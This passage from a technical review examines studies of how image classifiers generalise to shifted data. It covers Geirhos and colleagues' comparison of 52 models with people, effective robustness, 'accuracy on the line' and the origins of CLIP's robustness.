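| Standard ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1 | 0.240 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 (convolutional) | 1.3 million | 40.1 | 0.153 |

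In their published ranking by accuracy, Geirhos and colleagues placed people between CLIP and the ViT-L trained on 14 million images, and only two of the 52 models beat people on average. But the best models were more accurate than people on twelve of the 17 test sets. People were more accurate on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflicts and blur. All the human scores come from images shown for 200 milliseconds.

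Noisy Student's lead over the rest may also be partly due to larger input pictures. The paper describes all the models as receiving pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, but the preprocessing code in its appendix enlarges Noisy Student's pictures and feeds it 475 by 475. Enlarging a picture adds no information, but it lets the network spend more computation on it. How much this contributed is unknown.

### Self-supervised and adversarial training

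The eight self-supervised models all used the ResNet-50 design and learned without category labels. Each then received a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels so that it could classify images. Five scored between 46.8% and 57.1%, well within the range of the standard supervised networks.

The other three were versions of SimCLR, a self-supervised method with unusually strong augmentation: it crops, resizes, flips and blurs its training pictures and distorts their colours. The SimCLR networks scored 59.6%, 64.4% and 67.7%, and did particularly well on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, although their augmentations included none of these exact distortions. To find out whether the training objective or the augmentation was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues compared two of them with supervised networks of the same widths trained with the same augmentations. The supervised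 networks generalised just as well to the noise tests, so SimCLR's advantage over standard networks came mainly from how it altered its training pictures.

This is one of the few comparisons in the study that held most other factors fixed, and it is good evidence against the idea that removing labels makes a network more robust. However, it covers only one family of self-supervised methods and ImageNet pictures.

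The three SimCLR networks differ in width (the number of filters in each layer), so their scores also show the effect of width, which the paper's main comparisons do not isolate. Quadrupling the width raised accuracy by eight percentage points with the same 1.3 million pictures. The widest network matched an ordinary-width ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures. At least on this average, a larger network and stronger augmentation can therefore make up for a lot of missing data.

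Adversarial training had mixed effects. In this method, an algorithm changes each training picture slightly, within a set limit, to mislead the network, which then learns from the changed picture. Many researchers hoped that networks trained this way would rely on the same features as people. The group tested five ResNet-50s trained with limits from 0 (ordinary training) to 5.

Shape bias rose with every increase in the limit, and the networks with higher limits had a higher shape bias than nearly all the other models. But stronger adversarial training made the networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and a 90-degree rotation led to a 50% drop in accuracy. Average accuracy over the 17 test sets fell clearly only at the higher limits. It was 54.5% at a limit of 0, 55.1% at 0.5, 54.7% at 1, 53.0% at 3 and 50.1% at 5. At least in this group of networks, a higher shape bias did not bring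 higher OOD accuracy, contrary to what the earlier experiment with stylised pictures seemed to suggest.

Error consistency, by contrast, rose from 0.178 with ordinary training to 0.240 with the strongest adversarial training, about as high as that of the better SWSL network, which was trained on 940 million images. Changing the training method alone can therefore alter a network's similarity to people. Small differences call for some caution, however, because the network with a limit of 0 and the standard ResNet-50 in the table differ by 0.03 in error consistency and 1.4 points in accuracy, even though they have the same design and dataset.

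### Vision transformers

Geirhos and colleagues reported that vision transformers trained on one million images were better than standard convolutional networks, and that training on 14 million improved them further. They described the effects of architecture and data as apparently additive.

The individual scores support this only in part. With the smaller dataset, ViT-B and ViT-L, the medium and large transformers, scored 65.8% and 70.6%, compared with 62.1% for DenseNet-201, the best standard convolutional network. ViT-S, the small transformer, scored 57.9%, slightly below ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 and further below two of the DenseNets. With 14 million pictures, ViT-B improved by 1.1 points and ViT-L by 2.7, which is small compared with the roughly ten points that convolutional networks gained.

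A labelling error may explain this. The group downloaded the three smaller-dataset transformers from a public library called timm. Google, which developed the vision transformer, says that the version of ViT-B with the same patch size and picture size, whose weights also passed through timm, was trained first on the 14-million-picture ImageNet and then on the standard one. The name of timm's current file for the large model, *vit_large_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k*, indicates the same two stages. If the group used weights of this kind in 2021, the labels for ViT-B and ViT-L are wrong, and both models had learned from 14 million pictures.

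That is an inference from the model descriptions, and it may be wrong because the library has replaced some of its files over the years. If it is right, most of the evidence that transformers have an advantage at one million images disappears, because ViT-S would be the only transformer left on the smaller dataset, and several convolutional networks outperformed it. It would also explain why the larger dataset appeared to help transformers so little. In any case, the study provides little evidence on architecture because it included only five transformers from two sources, plus CLIP. Experiments that train transformers and convolutional networks under the same conditions are a better guide.

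### Larger datasets

Geirhos and colleagues found that OOD accuracy rose most when standard convolutional networks learned from more pictures. For example, the ResNet-50 design scored 55.9% with standard training on 1.3 million pictures, 65.4% in the BiT-M version with 14 million, and 67.7% in the SWSL version with 940 million.

The first increase in dataset size, about elevenfold, came with a gain of 9.5 points, and the second, 67-fold, with a gain of only 2.3. If dataset size alone were responsible, returns would be diminishing steeply. But the three networks also differ in other ways. BiT-M uses a revised ResNet design, and its training images cover about 21,000 classes, compared with 1,000 in standard ImageNet, so the composition of the data changed along with its size. The SWSL networks were trained on web images with partly machine-generated labels, which may well be less reliable than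 ImageNet's. The published scores can't separate these influences, and they don't show how many training examples, counting repeats, each network received.

Web data may also have included images like those in some of the test conditions, as the group suspected for CLIP, and the same could be true of Noisy Student and SWSL. This objection is weaker for BiT-M, which showed most of the gain even though its training set is not a private web collection. But the group did not search any of the training sets for images resembling the tests, so such images could explain part of BiT-M's improvement too.

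The group had mixed feelings about the result. They found an "intellectually disappointing element" in gains that came simply from more data, because cognitive science and neuroscience had offered many ideas for better architectures. They later presented the same work under the title *The bittersweet lesson*.

### The regression

To measure the influence of the three factors, the group fitted two linear regressions to the 52 models, one for OOD accuracy and one for error consistency. Each regression estimates how much of the variation in the score is associated with each predictor, taking the others into account. The predictors were architecture (transformer or convolutional network), training dataset size (standard ImageNet or larger) and training objective (supervised or self-supervised). The group added predictors one at a time and kept each one only if it explained significantly more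 of the variation.

Both regressions include an interaction term, which lets the effect of one factor depend on the value of another. The appendix reports the following p-values, each of which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the term had no real effect. It doesn't give the coefficients, so the published regressions show which effects the group could detect but not how large they were.

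| Term | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dataset | p = 0.000000005 | p = 0.00003 |
| Transformer or convolutional | p = 0.86 (not significant) | p = 0.019 |
| Supervised or self-supervised | not in the final model | p = 0.10 (not significant) |
| Dataset size × architecture | p = 0.017 | not in the final model |
| Dataset size × objective | not in the final model | p = 0.006 |
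| Share of variation explained (R²) | 58% | 50% |

The main text reports a significant effect of transformers and an interaction between dataset size and objective in its discussion of OOD accuracy, but the appendix shows that both results come from the regression for error consistency. The regression for accuracy showed no overall advantage for transformers, but it did show an interaction between dataset size and architecture.

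Among models trained on the smaller dataset, the published accuracies average 64.8% for transformers and 54.0% for convolutional networks, including the self-supervised and adversarially trained ones. Among models trained on more data, the averages are 70.3% and 69.7%. The interaction is that larger datasets were associated with a gain of about 16 points for convolutional networks but only 6 for transformers. If ViT-B and ViT-L were in fact trained on 14 million images, the regression placed them in the wrong group, and the interaction could be an artefact.

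The interaction between dataset size and objective is even less certain. All eight models that the paper lists as self-supervised were trained on standard ImageNet. Estimating this interaction requires at least one model with both a larger dataset and an objective other than ordinary supervision, and CLIP is the obvious candidate. Because the effect may depend on this one model, it is weak evidence about training objectives in general.

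The very small p-value for dataset size also needs care, because its calculation treats the 52 models as independent observations drawn at random from a large population. The researchers chose the models, partly because they were promising, and many are closely related. The twelve models with larger datasets come from only five families, and half of them are BiT-M networks that share a dataset and a training method. If something other than dataset size makes BiT-M robust, the regression will attribute that robustness to dataset size and count the six networks as independent evidence for it.

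Comparing the models' accuracies directly gives a simpler argument for the effect than the p-value does. All twelve models trained on a larger dataset were more accurate than any of the 24 standard convolutional networks. The lowest score in the first group was 65.4%, and the highest in the second was 62.1%. Of the 40 models listed as using standard ImageNet alone, only ViT-B, ViT-L and the widest SimCLR network scored above 65.4%. This is strong evidence that larger datasets are associated with higher accuracy across several architectures and training methods, but weaker evidence that the data caused the improvement, because teams with access to large datasets usually also train larger networks for longer.

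The regression recorded only whether a network was a transformer and counted other differences in depth, width and layout as unexplained variation, so it doesn't show that architecture has little effect. The 24 standard networks were trained on the same dataset with the same type of objective, yet their scores ranged from 40.1% to 62.1%. This 22-point range is larger than the average difference between the smaller and larger datasets. It is probably largely because some of these networks, such as SqueezeNet, are very small, and such networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs too.

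### Why CLIP did well

CLIP had the highest error consistency with people and ranked first when Geirhos and colleagues combined their three measures of similarity to people. Unlike a standard network, it had a transformer design and was trained on far more data to match pictures with text. The group tried to find out which of these differences explained its similarity to people.

They first considered the amount of data. Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images, against CLIP's 400 million, and had much higher OOD accuracy, but its error consistency with people was only 0.169, against 0.281 for CLIP. A large dataset therefore does not guarantee human-like errors. CLIP may still have needed its large dataset, because Noisy Student also differed from it in design, objective and labels. Noisy Student's high accuracy in itself also limited how consistent its errors could be with people's.

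The group next tested the effect of label quality. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong, and CLIP, which learned from captions, might have benefited from avoiding them. The group used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, then trained two ResNet-50s from scratch, one on CLIP's best guess for each picture and the other on CLIP's full set of probabilities. Neither was more robust than a standard ResNet-50.

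A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs remained about as fragile as before even when it learned from CLIP's labels, so CLIP's advantage does not pass to another network through its labels alone. The experiment is more informative about the effect of the pictures than about the effect of label errors. The two new networks agreed with ImageNet's original labels on only 63.5% and 64.6% of the validation pictures, and the second reproduced CLIP's probabilities almost exactly. If only 6% of the original labels are wrong, CLIP's labels must have contained many more errors than the ones they replaced. The effect of error-free labels is therefore still unknown.

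For the third test, the group used a CLIP model in which OpenAI had replaced the transformer with a ResNet-50. Its OOD results were "astonishingly poor", so the CLIP objective is not enough by itself. The transformer design is not enough either, because other transformers had lower error consistency than CLIP. The group concluded that architecture and objective interact, so that CLIP's objective works well with a transformer but badly with a ResNet-50.

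That ResNet-50 also matters for the argument about data, since OpenAI had trained it on the same 400 million image-caption pairs. Despite this much data, the convolutional network had poor robustness, against the general trend in the study. But the two CLIP models can't show that architecture interacts with the objective specifically. In this comparison CLIP's objective and the web dataset always occur together, so the transformer might equally have made better use of the web images. Separating the two would require training a transformer on CLIP's images with an ordinary objective, or on a smaller dataset with CLIP's objective. The 2021 study did neither, but later experiments examined the question further by varying CLIP's training data.

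### Which pictures people and models got wrong

On sketches, nearly all the models, including supervised, self-supervised and adversarially trained networks and transformers, made errors on many of the same pictures, while people made errors on different ones. The error patterns of some models trained on large datasets, especially CLIP and SWSL, fell between those of people and the other models. These were the first models the research group had found whose errors were more consistent with people's than with those of standard networks.

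This did not hold for all the test sets. On five of them (sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflicts and blur), a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people, so the more robust models also made more human-like errors. On the other twelve, the more robust models were no more consistent with people's errors. The group called these datasets "disappointing" and concluded that a substantial gap remained even where networks matched or exceeded human accuracy.

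The five promising test sets are also the ones on which people were more accurate than the models. A difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. If people are right on 90% of sketches, a network that is right on 50% can reach a kappa of at most 0.20 with them, but one that is right on 80% can reach 0.62. Better networks therefore have more room for human-like errors. If people are right on 60% of noisy pictures, the limit instead falls as a network's accuracy rises above 60%. It is 1 for a network that is also right on 60%, 0.55 for one at 80% and 0.15 for one at 95%.

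The contrast between the two groups of test sets may thus be partly due to the measure. If a network improved on noisy pictures until it was more accurate than people, its kappa could fall even if the same pictures had become difficult for it as for people. This would affect Noisy Student most. Klein and colleagues recommend tests on which people are right about half the time, because kappa then equals the share of human responses that a network would have to copy, whatever its accuracy.

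Agreement among people, the standard for comparison, also varies with difficulty. In many of the 2021 experiments, it rose at moderate levels of distortion and fell again at high levels. Xu and colleagues also found that how much people agreed, both in which pictures they got wrong and in which wrong answer they gave, differed markedly between levels of difficulty. An average over all levels can hide whether a network differs from people on the easier pictures or only on those where people no longer agree with each other.

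Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 scores and found that every model's confidence interval overlapped with that of the model next to it in the ranking. The order was fairly stable when they resampled the data, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88, where 1 means an identical ranking. The scores can therefore distinguish good models from poor ones, but a difference such as 0.237 against 0.240 is not meaningful.

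Later results suggest that more data alone does not close the remaining gap. The leaderboard of *modelvshuman*, the toolkit that the group released with its data, includes ViT-22B, a transformer trained on four billion images. One version reached 83.7% OOD accuracy, slightly above Noisy Student. The version with the most human-like errors had an error consistency of 0.281, the same as CLIP, which was trained on a tenth as many images.

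### Changing the dataset or the architecture

It was still unclear why networks with such different designs and objectives made errors on the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that the networks had learned the same shortcuts. Any sufficiently flexible network will probably learn the shortcuts in its dataset, and networks trained on the same dataset will then fail on the same pictures when those cues are missing.

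This led to two predictions. Networks with the same design but very different datasets should agree less than networks with different designs and the same dataset. A ResNet-50 should also agree more with another flexible network than with one whose design prevents it from learning most of the available cues. The group tested both predictions by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks. The table gives the error consistency for each pair.

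| ResNet-50 compared with | What differs | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional design | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | transformer instead of convolutional | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | dataset | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

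On sketches, the standard ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16, which has a different design, but only 0.44 with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures. The transformer also agreed with the standard ResNet-50 more than the stylised-picture ResNet-50 did. The order was the same on the other four test sets, although the difference on silhouettes was tiny. With only 160 silhouettes, a difference of 0.01 or 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

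The two ResNet-50s learned from the same number of pictures of the same objects, so the difference in their errors is evidence that the composition of the data matters. It does not show that a larger dataset would have the same effect. Some of the difference may also come from unequal accuracy. A network trained on stylised pictures should be much better at recognising them than a standard one, and this gap in accuracy limits kappa, as it does in the comparison with people.

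The results for BagNet-9, which learned from the same photographs as the standard ResNet-50, show that architecture can matter just as much as the dataset. Restricting the network to small patches changed the errors more than the new dataset did on sketches (error consistency of 0.31 compared with 0.44) and silhouettes (0.14 compared with 0.67). On the other three test sets, the new dataset changed them more. There is no common scale for comparing the size of a change like repainting every training picture with that of switching to a transformer. But the comparison fits the shortcut explanation, in which flexible networks trained on the same dataset learn much the same cues, and a design matters most when it prevents a network from using them.

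## Surveys of many trained models across benchmarks

The regression in the 2021 comparison did not control for each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some models may have done well on noise or sketches because they were better classifiers in general. Larger surveys address this by scoring each model on both an ordinary test set and a shifted one, and looking for models that do better on the shifted set than their ordinary score would predict. Like the 2021 comparison, most of these surveys are observational and use models that others have published, so they can cover hundreds of models.

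### Effective robustness

These surveys grew out of an attempt to recreate ImageNet's test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a gain on the old test set usually came with a larger gain on the new one. A model's accuracy on the original test set therefore predicts much of its accuracy on ImageNetV2.

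Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this into a measure. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\bigr),$$

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β a curve fitted to baseline models that had no special robustness training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the curve predicts 63% under the shift for a model with 76% ordinary accuracy. If the model reaches 70%, its effective robustness is 7 points. A second model with 85% ordinary accuracy, a prediction of 74% and an actual score of 74% has an effective robustness of zero, although it is the more accurate of the two on both tests.

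Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracies on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a straight line through raw percentages would eventually predict accuracies above 100%. On the logit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 67%.

A training method can also raise effective robustness by lowering ordinary accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little. The model then lies above the curve but is less accurate on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore also reported relative robustness, which is the model's shifted accuracy with the method minus its shifted accuracy without it. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

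*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" differently, to mean OOD accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. By this definition, the two models in the illustration would score 0.92 and 0.87. A model with 76% ordinary accuracy that lay exactly on the curve would score 0.83, so the ratio can rise with ordinary accuracy even among models with no special robustness.

### Altered pictures and new photographs

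Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data. In the synthetic conditions, a program had altered existing pictures, as in the laboratory tests with people. The seven natural shifts used unaltered images and included ImageNetV2, several sets of video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and cluttered rooms.

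Robustness to altered pictures poorly predicted robustness to new photographs. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. A few individual corruptions, including Gaussian blur, predicted natural shifts better, but training on them produced little effective robustness to those shifts. This limits how far the laboratory comparisons generalise, because a network that matches people on noisy photographs may still lose more accuracy than people do on new, clean ones.

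On newly collected photographs, nearly all the highly accurate models that were clearly above the curve had trained on more data than standard ImageNet contains, but the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the curve, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. Noisy Student, the most accurate model in the 2021 comparison, was 1.1 points above the curve; its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the predicted 8.6. More data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the curve.

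Taori and colleagues concluded that more varied training data was the only measure that improved robustness to several natural shifts. That is a fair summary of the overall pattern, but there were exceptions on particular tests:

- On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, models trained on more data gained up to 29.1 points. A combination of two augmentation methods gained 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained network gained 22.7.
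- On video frames, the test asked whether a model stayed right across neighbouring frames that look almost the same to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. Their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50s, so ordinary networks were still the more accurate choice.

The group also trained networks on smaller parts of ImageNet, using between a half and a thirty-second of the images per class, or only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. Adding more images of the same kind improved accuracy on ImageNetV2 only as much as the improvement on ImageNet predicted. All these training sets were smaller than ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show what happens beyond 1.3 million images.

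How researchers build a test set can also distort the curve. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A steep improvement on such a test may mean only that newer models make different mistakes from the model used to filter the photographs.

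### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity outside ImageNet. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other methods much older than deep networks. They plotted ordinary against shifted accuracy on a probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale but uses the bell curve, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

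| Models learned from | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | New photographs collected in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife camera traps, after pre-training on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
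| Wildlife camera traps only | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Within CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training time or number of training pictures moved it along the line, even when it learned from only 1% of the set. The old methods lay on the same line as the neural networks. Different designs should have formed separate lines if architecture made a large difference to robustness beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy, but on these tests they did not. Architecture may still matter greatly for OOD accuracy, since a better design moves a model up the line.

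The group offered a simple model of why such lines occur. Suppose that there are two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and that each picture is a point in *d* dimensions, scattered with standard deviation σ around a centre *yμ*. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θ·*x*. Its accuracy on the probit scale is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

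The shift moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one and β is now just a number, and it multiplies the scatter by γ. Putting these into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's direction aligns with the shift. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. For example, with α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy should reach about 82% under the shift.

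The derivation assumes that the classifier contains no information about Δ. Training data from other sources might contain information about the shift, and a model trained on it could then lie above the line. This is the coverage explanation again, and the evidence for it was mixed. Pre-training on ImageNet put the camera-trap models on a different line from those trained on camera traps alone, but left the CIFAR-10 and satellite models on their old lines. Miller and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's varied viewpoints helped with new camera positions but were of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

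### People on the same plot

These plots can include people too. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues asked five people, all authors of the paper, to label pictures by choosing from all 1,000 classes. Three had already spent months checking whether the labels that 72 models gave to some 40,000 test pictures were correct. These three then stayed away from the data for six months, and two newcomers joined them.

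All five trained on 3,000 other ImageNet pictures. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers, monkeys and beetles with immediate feedback, asked a dog expert for advice and wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. In the test, each labelled 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. They could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per class, and could take as long as they wanted. They took a median of 26 seconds per picture, whereas the laboratory experiments displayed each picture for only 200 milliseconds.

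About 18% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label, so the group accepted any of them.

| Observer | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp (EfficientNet-B8) | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes ResNeXt, one billion Instagram pictures | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
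| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D (newcomer) | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E (newcomer) | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

Person D and the FixRes network were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the network lost 5.9 points on the new pictures and the person lost 0.9. With 1,000 pictures per test set, the human losses are too small to distinguish from zero. Memory of the test pictures does not explain these small losses, because the two newcomers had never seen the pictures and still lost less than one point each. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the table does not show how large the gap is for newer ones.

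One reason for the difference may be that people did not learn to see from ImageNet. ImageNetV2 is probably no further from a person's experience than ImageNet is, whereas a network trained on ImageNet has specialised in ImageNet. Miller and colleagues found something similar when they tested networks trained on ImageNet, with no CIFAR training, on CIFAR-10 and its replication. The accuracy of these networks fell less from CIFAR-10 to the replication than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. It still fell, so specialisation explained only part of the drop.

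This also makes effective robustness harder to interpret for web-trained models. If a model has not trained on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy is not really in-distribution accuracy, and the model may be above the ImageNet curve partly because it has specialised less.

### Where the line breaks

Even the original survey contained shifts without a clear line. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44. As their theory predicted, it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images. The worst case was Camelyon17, where models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital not seen in training. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on those from the new one.

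In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting values and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes over the data. Across the retrained versions of nearly every network, higher accuracy at the training hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features. They found such trade-offs, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets.

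A shortcut can cause such a trade-off if the test reverses it, for instance by swapping the usual backgrounds of two animals. The more a network relies on the background, the better it scores on ordinary pictures and the worse it scores on those with swapped backgrounds. Earlier surveys could miss this trade-off because of the models they included. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ten networks with ten passes of retraining, the points formed a vertical band and the downward trends were no longer visible. Where there is a trade-off, choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy, as many researchers do, would miss the most robust one.

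Pooling pictures can hide failures in the same way as pooling models. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. They then searched each shifted test set for a large group of pictures on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The search gave every picture a weight and adjusted the weights to make the correlation between the two accuracies as negative as possible. They checked the result on models not used in the search.

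For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on ordinary and shifted data was 0.86 over the whole test set, but −0.60 on a group of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. For wildlife pictures from a new camera location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a group of 1,000. On PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches, the search could find a negative correlation on only about 250 of the 3,929 sketches.

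The search was designed to find pictures with negative correlations, so finding some is less surprising than the size of the groups. Random groups of pictures kept the positive trend. Mislabelled pictures could produce a negative trend, because a better model should agree with a wrong label less often. However, the pictures that models missed most often had a correlation near zero, which is evidence against label errors as the main cause. The effect was weaker but remained when the models used for the search and the check came from different architecture families. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive trend is "often" an artefact of aggregation. In the published abstract, they wrote "can be", which fits the variation between datasets better.

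For vision-language models, which like CLIP learn from pictures and text, accuracy on the ordinary pictures instead correlated positively with accuracy on the selected ones on every dataset (0.62 to 1.00). These models were tested without training on the tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues warned against reading the correlations as robustness. Such a model may have trained on neither set of pictures, or on both if its training data included the public datasets, and in either case the split between ordinary and selected pictures means little for it. The fitted lines may therefore be least informative for vision-language models, which now matter most.

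### Larger datasets, larger models and newer recipes

Subtracting a baseline removes only the differences in robustness that ordinary accuracy can predict, and does not separate the possible causes of the rest. As in the 2021 comparison, larger datasets tend to come with larger networks, longer training and newer augmentation, and any of these could raise a network's robustness above the baseline.

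Two networks in Taori and colleagues' survey used Google's private collection of 300 million images. Noisy Student was above the curve and the ResNet-101 was slightly below it, so the images alone weren't enough to put a network above the curve. The two networks also differed in design, size, labels and training method, and we can't tell from the survey which of these differences helped.

With newer models, too, a survey that records only the type of architecture could also credit it with an effect of the training recipe. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers on style changes and other shifts of gradually increasing strength. Larger models were more robust, partly because they were more accurate to begin with. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was more robust than the basic vision transformer of similar size. But it was less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a newer training recipe,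 even though ConvNeXt had higher ordinary accuracy.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, partly separated these factors by training their own networks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a deeper network three times as wide on subsets of the larger ImageNet, ranging from 1 million to 13 million pictures. They paired every dataset size with every length of training, then trained all the networks further on standard ImageNet.

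More data and a larger network each helped, and they helped more together. Training the larger network on the largest dataset for the longest time, instead of the smallest for the shortest, removed 20% to 30% of the errors on most of the shifted tests. Replacing the small network with the large one removed 5% to 20%, and this gain generally grew with more data and longer training. But unless the network had all 13 million pictures, the longest training schedule gave lower accuracy than a shorter one, probably because the network overfitted to pictures it had seen many times.

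To find out what the networks had gained, the group built a test called SI-Score. They pasted 614 objects onto 867 natural backgrounds and varied one property at a time: the object's size from 1% to 100% of the picture, its position over a grid of 441 places, or its rotation in steps of 20 degrees. With more training data, accuracy varied less with each property. The networks improved most on small objects and on objects near the edge of the picture, where accuracy was measured relative to the networks' best positions. For position and rotation, more data had a stronger effect on the larger network.

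This seems to conflict with Taori and colleagues' finding that the number of ImageNet pictures had no effect on effective robustness. But Djolonga and colleagues measured errors under the shift without subtracting a baseline, so some of their gain may reflect better classification in general. They did find that accuracy on ImageNet improved only marginally by comparison, and the SI-Score results compare each network with its own best conditions, which removes some of that general improvement. The studies also covered different ranges. Taori and colleagues stopped at 1.3 million pictures, and Djolonga and colleagues started near there. Djolonga and colleagues' results are good evidence that a larger dataset from one source can make a network less sensitive to position, size and rotation, if the network is large enough to benefit. Unlike experiments on data composition, their study did not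 vary the source while holding the number of pictures fixed.

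## Experiments that change the training data

Djolonga and colleagues varied the number of training pictures but took them all from one source. Web-scale datasets are hundreds of times larger than ImageNet, and they also contain many drawings, paintings and other kinds of image that ImageNet mostly lacks. The robustness of web-trained networks might therefore come from the size of their datasets or from what is in them.

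Controlled experiments can help to separate the effects of dataset size and composition. Researchers keep the network and the training objective fixed, then change the number, source or variety of training images. If size itself matters, adding images of the same kind should make the network more robust, whereas if composition matters, exchanging some images for others should do so even when the total stays the same. The answer also depends on how robustness is measured, because a change can raise OOD accuracy without raising effective robustness, which is the OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

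### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

OpenAI's CLIP models lost only about 6 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, about half as much as most ImageNet-trained networks. The 2021 comparison with people could not explain results like this, because it included CLIP's objective and its web images only in combination. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate their effects in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They considered five explanations: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to give matching pairs similar internal descriptions and other pairs different ones.

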